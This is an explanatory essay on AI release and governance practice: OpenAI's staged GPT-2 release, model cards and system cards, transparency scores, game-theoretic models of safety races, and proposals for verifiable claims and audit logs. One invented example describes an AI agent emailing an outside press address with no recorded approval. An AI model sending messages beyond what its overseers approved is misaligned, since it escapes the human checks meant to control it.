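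In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people could use language models to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam or abuse. It withheld its full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), along with the training data and code, and released a version about a twelfth of that size. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also quoted its Charter, in which it had predicted that safety concerns would reduce what it published.

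In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, but in May it announced a staged release. MIT Technology Review pointed out the change of position at the time. The dates come from OpenAI's own account of the experiment, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Published at the same time |
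|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a better detector |

Between releases, OpenAI arranged for four outside institutions to study the larger models. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* story, picked the most readable results and asked people whether the stories were credible. About 66% of readers believed the stories from the 355-million-parameter model. About 75% believed those from the two larger models, which was statistically similar to the share for real articles.

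A follow-up study used software for the filtering, as a large spam campaign might. OpenAI reported credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of ten for the three model sizes. Readers often noticed mistakes and explained them away. The small gap between the two largest models made OpenAI more willing to release the full model, but most of the increase had come with the August release. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one can approve a large increase in several small steps.

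A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and the resulting models wrote propaganda that fitted each ideology. An existing detector missed most of this text but almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred would be reason to suspect a network of accounts. The other two partners, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, studied the model's biases and how well software could detect its text after fine-tuning.

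OpenAI's best detector of machine-written text was right about 95% of the time, but it would still wrongly flag many human posts on a site where people wrote most of them. If a website received a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and the detector was wrong about 5% of each kind, it would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. OpenAI thought a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

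OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate. It found discussions of misuse, mostly among people with little technical skill, and a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone had carried them out. This is fairly weak evidence that GPT-2 was safe to release. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not easily observe skilled criminals or governments, and for most of the nine months only the smaller models were public.

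### The argument over withholding it

Many specialists disliked OpenAI's decision. Jeremy Howard summarised their complaints the day after the announcement in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). They thought GPT-2 was just a larger version of an earlier model, and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate hype. Howard, who had helped to develop the techniques behind such models, thought the first complaint missed the point, because showing that something can be done is often the hardest part of developing a technology.

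Howard was less sure that withholding GPT-2 would help. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and the new one had about ten times as many parameters. Renting 80 processors for a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 after some trial and error. A government trying to disrupt a foreign election could easily afford that, but a small research group could not. Withholding would therefore give everyone a few months to prepare, while keeping the model from many of the people who might build defences against it. He didn't reach a verdict. Solaiman and colleagues later conceded part of his point when they wrote that staged release would mainly affect people with low or moderate skills.

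The online magazine The Gradient published essays on both sides of the debate. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described the announcement as the end of OpenAI's "love affair with open source". The reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, argued that AI research could not continue sustainably unless researchers considered, before releasing a model, how people might misuse it.

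Researchers could test one part of this dispute, whether releasing a model helps defenders detect its output. A group at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built GROVER, a similar model that wrote fake news, and found that it was good at detecting its own output. They concluded that releasing such models helps defenders. But OpenAI got its best detection results by training a different model, RoBERTa, on samples of GPT-2's text. If that holds generally, defenders need plenty of samples more than the model itself, and OpenAI had published samples from all four sizes of GPT-2 in May. Outsiders still needed the model to study what fine-tuning could do, as the Middlebury group had when it fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda.

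Other people could also build their own copies, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University released a 1.5-billion-parameter copy before OpenAI released the original. They pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

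OpenAI replied that it had expected this. In February it had written that some researchers could reproduce the model, and that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to talk. The charge of seeking publicity is harder to settle because it concerns motive. OpenAI explained its reasons openly, as the 2018 report had asked, paid attention to outside studies and released everything within nine months, which is more than a stunt would have required. But the announcement attracted a lot of publicity, and OpenAI itself believed that this had prompted the talk of misuse on the forums it was watching.

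### Staged access after 2019

A few other developers followed OpenAI's example that year. The GROVER team released its model in stages, Hugging Face decided not to release some of its own models, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, released only a small version of its text generator. By November, though, others had released language models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI still finished its staged release as planned, to give the field one complete test case, and documented the process well.

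OpenAI had trouble coordinating with other laboratories. It usually could not find out how far they had got in replicating its model, because researchers tend to keep unpublished work private. Sharing the model with partners was also slow because each agreement had to be negotiated separately. The Partnership on AI, which worked with OpenAI on these issues, later developed that work into general guidance on publishing research.

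The agreements also gave OpenAI considerable power over the people studying its model. Partners had to submit papers to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission, but only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) noted a related problem, that auditors may fear losing early access if they report something unflattering. It proposed that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, choose who gets access.

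Developers have largely moved from staging releases by model size to staging them by user. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can admit outside testers first, then some customers and finally the public, and it can withdraw access if something goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues described this approach as central access in 2018, and it is now common for closed models, which users cannot download. It also lets a company charge for each use and hide its methods from rivals, so companies would probably have adopted it even without concerns about misuse.

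A developer that still has the only copy of a model can also decide not to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of a new model, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

The developer of an open-weight model has no such option after release. Anyone who downloads the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, can run the model, alter it and pass it on. The developer cannot recall those copies, even after it stops offering the file. In 2022, Stability AI tried to combine the two approaches with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by offering it first on a hosted service and planning to release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch. The leak took away most of the time for studying harms, work that often takes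 months.

### Datasheets and model cards

Even after a carefully staged release, users have to work out what a model is good for. In 2018, two groups, both including the researcher Timnit Gebru, proposed documents that would give users this information. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed a datasheet for every dataset, modeled on the sheets that describe an electronic component's test results and recommended uses. They wanted these because a model tends to reproduce the faults in its training data. They cited three commercial programs that were nearly perfect at classifying the gender of lighter-skinned men but made errors on up to 33% of darker-skinned women.

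A datasheet contains answers to seven groups of questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and labelling, recommended uses, distribution and maintenance. If the data concerns people, for example, the creators must state whether those people consented and whether they can withdraw their consent. Gebru and colleagues wanted creators to read the questions before collecting data, when they could still change their plans, and did not want software to fill in the answers. They also warned that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

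*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- or two-page card for a trained model. The card gives the model's details, intended uses, performance measures, test data and training data, along with ethical considerations and warnings. Its central part is the results, which developers report separately for different groups of people, and for combinations such as older women, because a good average can hide poor performance for some groups.

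"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes an example card for a program that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. The card recommends the program for light-hearted uses, such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures, and warns against using it to judge emotions. The program's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, and it missed many real smiles among men of all ages. The card also notes that the program had not been tested by race or skin type. This single page would show a company that it shouldn't use the program to assess job applicants.

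Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on its creators' honesty. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards well enough to prevent misleading ones, so they also wanted outside audits. Someone still has to check a card's claims, even if they are what Brundage and colleagues called "verifiable claims" in 2020.

The idea caught on quickly among researchers. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports more than 2,000 citations for each of the two papers. Hugging Face made model cards a normal part of its platform. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 cards, found that they had a moderate effect on model downloads, which gives developers a small commercial reason to write them.

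### From model cards to system cards

OpenAI published a model card for GPT-2 in November 2019, based on Mitchell and colleagues' format. It used the card to report biases it had found, such as the model's tendency to describe criminals as men. But the format was better suited to a program with one task, such as a smile detector, which has a few intended uses and a clear error rate. A general-purpose language model has far more uses, many of which its developer cannot foresee.

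Companies therefore began writing longer documents called system cards, which cover the safety testing of a deployed system, including its filters and other safeguards. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in 2023. A system card typically reports capability scores, tests for dangerous abilities, and the results of red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, information like the capability scores can tempt rivals to cut corners, although companies would advertise their scores even without a card.

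By 2026, documentation of this kind was routine at most leading developers. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns the documents into trading cards, covers at least 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including nine successive OpenAI models. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) introduced the project in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* and found that most models come with some combination of benchmark results, safety evaluations, system cards and technical reports.

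They also found these documents hard to compare. Companies often test different things, and when two report the same benchmark (a standard set of test questions), they may use different versions or settings. A customer or regulator therefore cannot easily tell which of two rival models is safer. Mitchell and colleagues expected customers to compare cards and choose the better model, so this difficulty weakens the competitive pressure they had hoped for.

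Frequent releases can also spread a model's documentation across several cards. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, issued for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, describes the safeguards as largely the same as those in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so a reader may need all three. Its introduction summarizes the training data in one sentence, as a mix of public internet material, data from partners, and text from users, human trainers and researchers, which is much less detail than developers would need to give to answer Gebru and colleagues' questions.

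### How complete the documents are

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on how much they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was about 40 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

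Part of that fall comes from changes in the index, which added new indicators and included xAI and two Chinese companies for the first time. But companies in both editions generally lost points as well. OpenAI fell by 14 points, Meta by 29 and the French company Mistral by 37, while Anthropic, Google and Amazon lost between two and six. The 2024 scores may also have been unusually high, because every company scored that year had filed a report for the index, often with new information. In 2025, Anthropic and Mistral were among six companies that did not file one, so the researchers had to search for the information themselves. Some information disclosed in 2024 was also missing in 2025, including the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind AI21 Labs' model.

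IBM's score of 95, the highest in the index's history, shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies and does not compete at the frontier. Most frontier developers scored much lower. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all finished in the middle group, which averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from a very good one.

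Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models. They disclosed more about their safety and capability tests, but often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. This matters because a model trained on the questions may reproduce answers from its training data.

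xAI, with a score of 14, is the clearest case of missing documentation at a large developer. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, it shared no information about its model's data, its risks or what it did to reduce them. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that the model in question was Grok 3, and that the index assessed OpenAI on o3 and Anthropic on Claude 4. All three companies have released newer models since, so the scores may not describe their present conduct. California and the European Union have also begun to require some disclosure by law.

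Model cards are also missing in narrower fields, including some where errors do great harm. Online platforms use image classifiers to find child sexual abuse material, and for years relied on a few products whose makers published almost nothing about how well they worked. In November 2026, OpenAI released such a classifier with a model card and detailed test results. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcomed it as a rare step in the field and wrote that other makers had been reluctant to go first. Margaret Mitchell, one of the article's five authors, had proposed model cards eight years earlier.

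## The 2019 argument that cooperation can be made rational

A developer that adopts a costly precaution before its rivals do may lose ground to them. In July 2019, while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages, three of its researchers, Askell and two colleagues, asked when a company interested only in profit should take that risk. They assumed this motive to study a bad case. They did not think AI companies cared only about profit, and warned that treating companies as if they did could help to make it true.

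Askell and colleagues used "responsible development" to mean keeping the risk of harm at a level most people would tolerate, with evidence most people would accept. A responsible company tests its system, studies the likely effects on society, and is willing to delay or abandon the project. They argued that companies in a race may fail to do this even if they would all prefer to, but that changing their incentives or their trust in each other could solve the problem.

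### Why safety may not pay

Askell and colleagues gave several reasons why customers, courts and regulators put too little pressure on AI companies to be careful. Even a developer might not know how its system would fail, so an overconfident company could unintentionally spend too little on safety.

Many of the people harmed are not customers. If a court buys biased software to help decide which defendants to hold before trial, the harm falls on the defendants rather than the court. Lawsuits only help when someone can trace the harm to a particular company and that company can pay. It may be impossible to tell whose system made people trust online sources less, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company responsible long before it had compensated everyone.

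Regulators might also be too slow. If AI advanced suddenly, one company could gain a huge lead before customers, courts or governments could react.

A company that was sure of coming first would still spend on safety as far as these pressures made it worthwhile. In a race, it must also consider the time that safety work takes. Askell and colleagues thought that companies might eventually cut safety spending so much that winning would barely be worthwhile. They wanted companies to cooperate on safety but keep competing on everything else, because competition can benefit customers even when it creates a collective action problem for the companies, as in a price war.

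### When cooperation is rational

Askell and colleagues model the choice as a game between two companies. A company cooperates if it keeps its safety spending at an acceptable level, and defects otherwise. The table shows what the first company can expect in each case.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Company cooperates** | a | b |
| **Company defects** | c | d |

So a is the company's payoff if both are careful, and b is its payoff if it is careful alone. If it cuts corners while its rival is careful, it gets c, and if both cut corners, it gets d. Let p be the probability, in the company's own estimation, that the rival will cooperate. Cooperating is then rational if

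p·a + (1−p)·b > p·c + (1−p)·d

The left side is the company's expected payoff from cooperating, and the right side is its expected payoff from defecting. The rival does the same calculation with its own payoffs and estimate.

Suppose a = 10, b = −6, c = 8 and d = 0. Cooperating is worth 16p − 6 and defecting is worth 8p, so the company should cooperate only if p is above 0.75. If each company is 70% sure that the other will cooperate, both defect and get 0, although both could have had 10 by cooperating. Each can then cite the other's defection as proof that it was right to be suspicious.

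The inequality gives five ways to make cooperation more likely.

| Factor | Meaning | Change in the example | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Trust | Each company is more confident that the other will cooperate | p rises from 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.75 (now met) |
| Shared Upside | Both gain more if both cooperate | a rises from 10 to 14 | 0.5 |
| Low Exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | b rises from −6 to −2 | 0.5 |
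| Low Advantage | Exploiting a careful rival gains less | c falls from 8 to 4 | 0.5 |
| Shared Downside | Both lose more if both defect | d falls from 0 to −4 | 0.5 |

The four payoff changes have equal effects only because of the numbers chosen here. (A footnote in the paper has b and c moving the wrong way, but the inequality shows the right direction.)

Trust is not always enough to make cooperation rational. If c is 12 and the other payoffs stay at their original values, p would have to exceed 1.5, which is impossible. Even a company certain that its rival would cooperate would get 12 by betraying it and only 10 by cooperating. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The original payoffs describe a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Good evidence that the other side will cooperate can solve a stag hunt, but in a one-off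 prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs. For example, a fine of 4 for defecting would reduce c from 12 to 8 and d from 0 to −4, making cooperation rational whenever p was above 0.5.

Companies also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Suppose c is 12 again, there is no fine, and each company cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. A company that defects gains 2 once and loses 10 in every later round, so it loses overall if the chance of another round is always greater than one in six. Askell and colleagues therefore thought that their single-round table was, if anything, too pessimistic. But they noted that very rapid progress could make the race more like a single round, which would weaken the threat of retaliation.

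### Four strategies

Askell and colleagues first recommended correcting mistaken beliefs, such as the idea that safety risks are negligible or that companies' interests conflict more than they do. They pointed to the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, whose many signatories agreed to avoid an arms race. Such public statements can show companies that others share their concern, though a company planning to defect could sign one too. They also warned that hostile talk about AI rivals could be self-fulfilling.

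Second, companies could work together on research they all need, such as methods for proving mathematically that software behaves as intended, datasets for safety research, and defences against fake media. If everyone can use the results, safety costs each company less. The researchers also get to know one another and learn what other laboratories are working on. Trade secrets and antitrust law limit how much companies can collaborate.

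The third strategy was to let outsiders see more of how companies develop AI. A company could explain its release decisions, admit visitors to its laboratory or pay people who find flaws. Askell and colleagues suggested that each company disclose a little more as others did, so that none risked much at any one step. They did not want companies to publish everything, since some code and data are private or dangerous.

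The paper's last strategy was to reward high standards and penalise low ones, for example through public praise or criticism, customers who favour safer products, fines, or early access to the newest computing hardware. It's the most promising of the four in a prisoner's dilemma because it directly changes what a company gets for defecting. The others mostly build trust or make safety cheaper, which may not be enough if companies still benefit from cutting corners.

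Some agreements between companies would also change the payoffs. Askell and colleagues mentioned OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a rival, and agreements to share the winner's profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) later studied a promise to share profits, building on Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race. A company that would have to give away much of an enormous profit has less reason to take risks to win it.

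These strategies are quite general, and Askell and colleagues thought detailed long-term prescriptions would be premature. They did not estimate the payoffs for a real company, so their table can show whether a policy makes cooperation more or less attractive, but not whether the effect is large enough to make cooperation rational.

### Nuclear power and chemicals

Both of the paper's examples of self-regulation followed disasters. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island, as Ellis recounted in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015). The American chemical industry started Responsible Care a decade later, while its reputation was still damaged by the 1984 leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands.

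Responsible Care had more than 100 recommended practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. When King and Lenox studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the trade association behind the program had never expelled a member for falling short. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox compared toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Members also improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis, but a stricter analysis that controlled for fixed differences between companies found no significant effect. The evidence that the programme slowed its members' improvement is therefore weak, and there is no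 sign that it sped it up. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, and King and Lenox thought the programme might have pushed non-members to improve by drawing attention to them. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what the programme achieved.

They attributed the poor result to the fact that a company could join for the good name and then do little, because outsiders could not easily tell members apart. Members of the Partnership on AI could do the same. The American Chemistry Council's *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry* states that Responsible Care now requires third-party audits, so the study describes a weaker programme than today's.

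INPO had more power over its members. Teams that included staff from other nuclear operators inspected each plant. According to a presentation published by the think tank CSIS, the reports were confidential, but the ratings affected insurance premiums, and pressure from INPO could lead to a shutdown. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its assessment to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a plant to close. In the payoff table, the threat of closure reduces both c and d. A consultant quoted in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* said that INPO's oversight "goes well beyond what the NRC does".

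The best-known study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* by Joseph Rees, judged it a surprising success. Ellis, a former head of INPO, subtitled his talk "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?". King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the regulator as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", but they also mention two other advantages he saw: the nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and government regulation had reduced economic competition between them. Nuclear operators therefore had less to gain from getting ahead of each other, so c may have been low before INPO did anything. The leading AI developers are also few, but they compete for the same customers, investors and researchers, so an AI version of INPO would probably need stronger enforcement than the original.

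The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) criticized INPO's arrangement with the regulator, arguing that the industry had captured the regulator and that both had allowed serious safety problems to persist. INPO and the regulator still work closely together, and jointly prepared the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Whether that closeness is a strength depends on how willing the regulator is to act against the industry.

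### Danger and the length of the race

The 2019 argument assumes at least a moderate advantage in coming first, as its authors acknowledged. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, wrote mainly about powerful nations and doubted that winning would let one completely dominate the others. If the same is true of companies, they may gain less than they think by exploiting a careful rival. But companies act on what they believe, so they can still race for an advantage that doesn't exist until someone persuades them otherwise.

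Askell and colleagues also left open how dangerous the race would be and how long it would last. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which both matter. Simulated developers race in pairs over many rounds. Safe developers pay for precautions and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers move at a higher speed, v, but with probability r they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most.

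If the prize is large and close, the annual profits along the way hardly matter. Two unsafe developers finish v times as fast as two safe ones, but each loses its winnings with probability r. Both do better by being safe if (1 − r)·v < 1, or equivalently r > 1 − 1/v. Safety spreads through the population only if r exceeds a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3v), because an unsafe developer also takes the whole prize when it races a safe one.

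At a speed of v = 1.5, these thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. If the risk of a setback is above 0.78, developers learn to be safe without regulation. Between 0.33 and 0.78, they would all do better if everyone were safe, but they end up unsafe, which is the situation Askell and colleagues feared. Below 0.33, they do best when all are unsafe, so forcing them to take precautions makes them worse off.

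This last result is of little use for judging what is best for society, because the model counts only the developers' gains and losses. The model leaves out harm to people outside the race, which was one of the main reasons Askell and colleagues expected companies to spend too little on safety.

The model weakens their hope that repeated dealings would help. Some simulated developers start out safe and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round. In a short race, this threat of retaliation does not change the thresholds, because the prize for winning is far larger than anything at stake in a single round. In a long race, where the prize is far off, such developers can help keep others working safely, especially when outsiders rarely detect unsafe work. But overly strict monitoring in a long race can discourage risks that would have benefited the developers overall.

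In Han and colleagues' model, more competitors make the problem worse because one unsafe team can beat any number of safe ones. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reached a related conclusion, that dividing an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) modelled developers who could reward or punish one another. These incentives could get them out of the dilemma, but badly chosen ones could amount to over-regulation.

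### Partial and hidden cooperation

In the 2019 table, each company either cooperates or defects, and each can see exactly which the other has done. Askell and colleagues admitted that neither assumption was realistic. A real company can reduce its testing slightly, and its rivals may not notice.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) dropped the first assumption by letting two companies change their speed at any time. In its model, knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk can grow as the gap widens. The companies can race at full speed or "pace", advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

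When the risk is low enough, both companies profit more from racing than from pacing together. They have no collective action problem, and more trust would not help, even if the public would much prefer them to slow down. When the risk is high, a company gains by slowing down even if its rival does not. In between, mutual racing and mutual pacing can each sustain themselves. In one such case, two equally advanced companies each get a payoff of 0.40 if both pace and about 0.345 if both race, but a company with a small lead gets only about 0.340 if it slows down temporarily while its rival keeps racing. This closely resembles a stag hunt, in which each company should cooperate only if it expects the other to.

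Faster progress on safety makes pacing possible at lower levels of risk, because the companies give up less speed. This supports the 2019 proposal for joint safety research, although in the model faster progress never rules out a race.

Fudenberg and Koh then supposed that each company could hide a new AI system's capability until release. In the middle range, pacing may then hold only if the delay before rivals learn of the capability is short. If it is long, a company can secretly build a lasting lead before its rival responds. They suggested that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as the research group METR, could shorten the delay. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing rivals' capabilities could increase the danger, but teams in that older model choose their level of safety once and cannot react to one another. Leading developers release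 systems several times a year and can change their plans, so the newer model probably describes them better.

Even so, more openness does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can't resume development once they stop, and neither is sure that the other would ever stop. With little trust, both race until disaster strikes. With a lot of trust, two sensible companies will almost certainly stop. With moderate trust, either can happen, and detecting a rival's decision faster may at first make things worse, because each company prefers to wait until the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection is fast enough. The gradual increase in openness that Askell and colleagues recommended might pass through the stage where faster detection makes things worse, though disclosing a little more information is much less risky for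 a company than stopping for good.

### People in a simulated race

All these models assume that companies weigh up their payoffs sensibly or learn from those that do well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave by having 338 participants play a race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate reward. Unsafe choices also raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

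The results supported neither the researchers' prediction that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, nor their prediction that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their opponents. In the fullest version of the analysis, an unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round. Players who had fallen behind also seemed more willing to take risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions, so it only weakly supports the paper's title.

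Since the researchers had not planned these comparisons, someone should test them again with new players. AI models may be poor substitutes for people here. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had leading language models play the same game and found that the models tended towards extreme strategies, while people's choices varied more.

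## The April 2020 report and its ten proposals

Companies can more easily trust each other to be careful if they can check each other's claims. On 16 April 2020, Brundage, Avin and colleagues published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which made ten recommendations for helping rivals, regulators and the public check developers' claims. Five were technical and covered logs, ways of looking inside models, methods for protecting private data, secure chips and measurements of computing power. Engineers have since made progress on several of these, but outsiders can still rarely use them to check what a leading developer says.

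### The workshop and the authors

The report grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. The 35 participants included Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who published their paper on cooperation three months later. The finished report has 59 authors with 30 affiliations between them. Ten listed OpenAI as an affiliation and five listed Google, while most of the others came from universities and research institutes. None listed DeepMind, Facebook or Microsoft. All 59 contributed ideas or text, but most did not necessarily agree with everything in the report.

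The group originally wanted to write about trust in AI development in general. It narrowed the subject to verifiable claims as reviewers commented on drafts, partly because it lacked the expertise to cover every aspect of trust. It also admitted that the workshop had included too few women, people of colour and people from low-income communities.

Haydn Belfield, one of the five lead authors, thought that almost all developers wanted to act responsibly but had not known what concrete steps to take. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, a statement from CSER, a Cambridge research centre, he urged them to "move beyond well-meaning ethical principles". This was optimistic, because if companies cut corners for fear of falling behind, as Askell and colleagues had argued, a list of good practices will not be enough to stop them.

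### From a promise to a checkable claim

Brundage and colleagues listed six claims that a developer might make. One was that it would follow its own rules for using data, which an auditor could check against records of who had used the data and why. Another was "we will act in a way that aligns with society's interests". It is hard to imagine a record that would prove this false, because people disagree about what society's interests are.

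Safety engineers in aviation, nuclear power and defence already used a method called Claims, Arguments and Evidence to be more precise. An engineer might claim that a reactor's cooling system will keep working if one pump fails, and present test results as evidence. The engineer must also set out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim, so that a critic can challenge a particular step.

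*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a firm that uses an AI agent to summarise documents and email them, and promises that "a person approves every external email". The promise does not specify what counts as approval, which dates it covers or where an auditor could find the approvals. Zhao's checkable version covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. A signed-in person must have approved the recipient and the attachment beforehand, under version 3 of a named policy.

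The checkable version also names three records: the agent's own log, a separate server's log of approvals, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. It sets the rule for reaching a verdict before anyone reads these records. One unapproved email refutes the claim. To support the claim, the records must capture every relevant email and show that each was approved. If a necessary record is missing, the auditor calls the claim undecidable and names the record that would have settled it.

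In the example, the agent emailed a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from a user in the chat window, but the server's log contains no approval for the email. If the server's log is complete, the claim is false, even if the firm handled its other emails carefully. The firm could have defended its original promise by arguing that the confirmation counted as approval.

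### The ten recommendations

| Proposal | What Brundage and colleagues recommended |
|---|---|
| Third-party audits | A coalition should set up a task force to research how to conduct and pay for them |
| Red teaming | Developers should run exercises and share good practices and tools |
| Bias and safety bounties | Developers should pilot them |
| Incident sharing | Developers should share more information about AI incidents |
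| Audit trails | Standards bodies should develop requirements for safety-critical uses, with academia and industry |
| Interpretability | Developers and funders should support research, especially for risk assessment and audits |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Developers should build, share and use tools, and measure them against common standards |
| Secure hardware | Industry and academia should develop security features for AI chips, or agree how to use existing secure hardware |
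| Measurement of computing power | One or more laboratories should estimate in great detail what a single project used |
| Computing power for academics | Governments should substantially increase funding |

Most of the proposals are modest, and none would make a company delay a release. The task force on audits would only have to research them, and a single laboratory could carry out the recommendation on computing power by publishing one estimate. Only the last proposal clearly requires a lot of money, which would come from governments.

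Brundage and colleagues asked for so little because nobody had established how to audit an AI system, and they were unsure which claims most needed checking. Small requests are also easier for competing companies to accept. But in terms of Askell and colleagues' table of payoffs, the proposals mainly increase trust, so they would help most where companies already prefer to cooperate if others do.

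### Audit trails

An audit trail is a log that lets someone trace what a system did and, ideally, how its developer designed and tested it. Aircraft carry flight recorders for this purpose, and the nuclear industry follows a safety standard, IEC 61508, that specifies which records to keep. In 2020 AI developers could already record code changes, training runs and all of a model's outputs, but they had no comparable standard for which records an investigator would need.

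ISO and IEC registered a project for the standard *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* in March 2024, almost four years after the April 2020 report. The document sets out common requirements for recording events in AI systems and a model for organising the information. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), it reached its final draft in spring 2026, while a related European standard reached an earlier stage. Both were still unfinished that September.

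Brundage and colleagues wanted such standards to be free. DIN, the German standards body, sells the 2025 draft from €105.20. A leading developer could easily afford this, but the price could discourage a small campaign group from finding out what the developer should have recorded.

The delay has also affected the law. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, found that only one of the standards, on quality management, had come out. The logging duty will apply from December 2027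 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products, so no developer has to comply yet.

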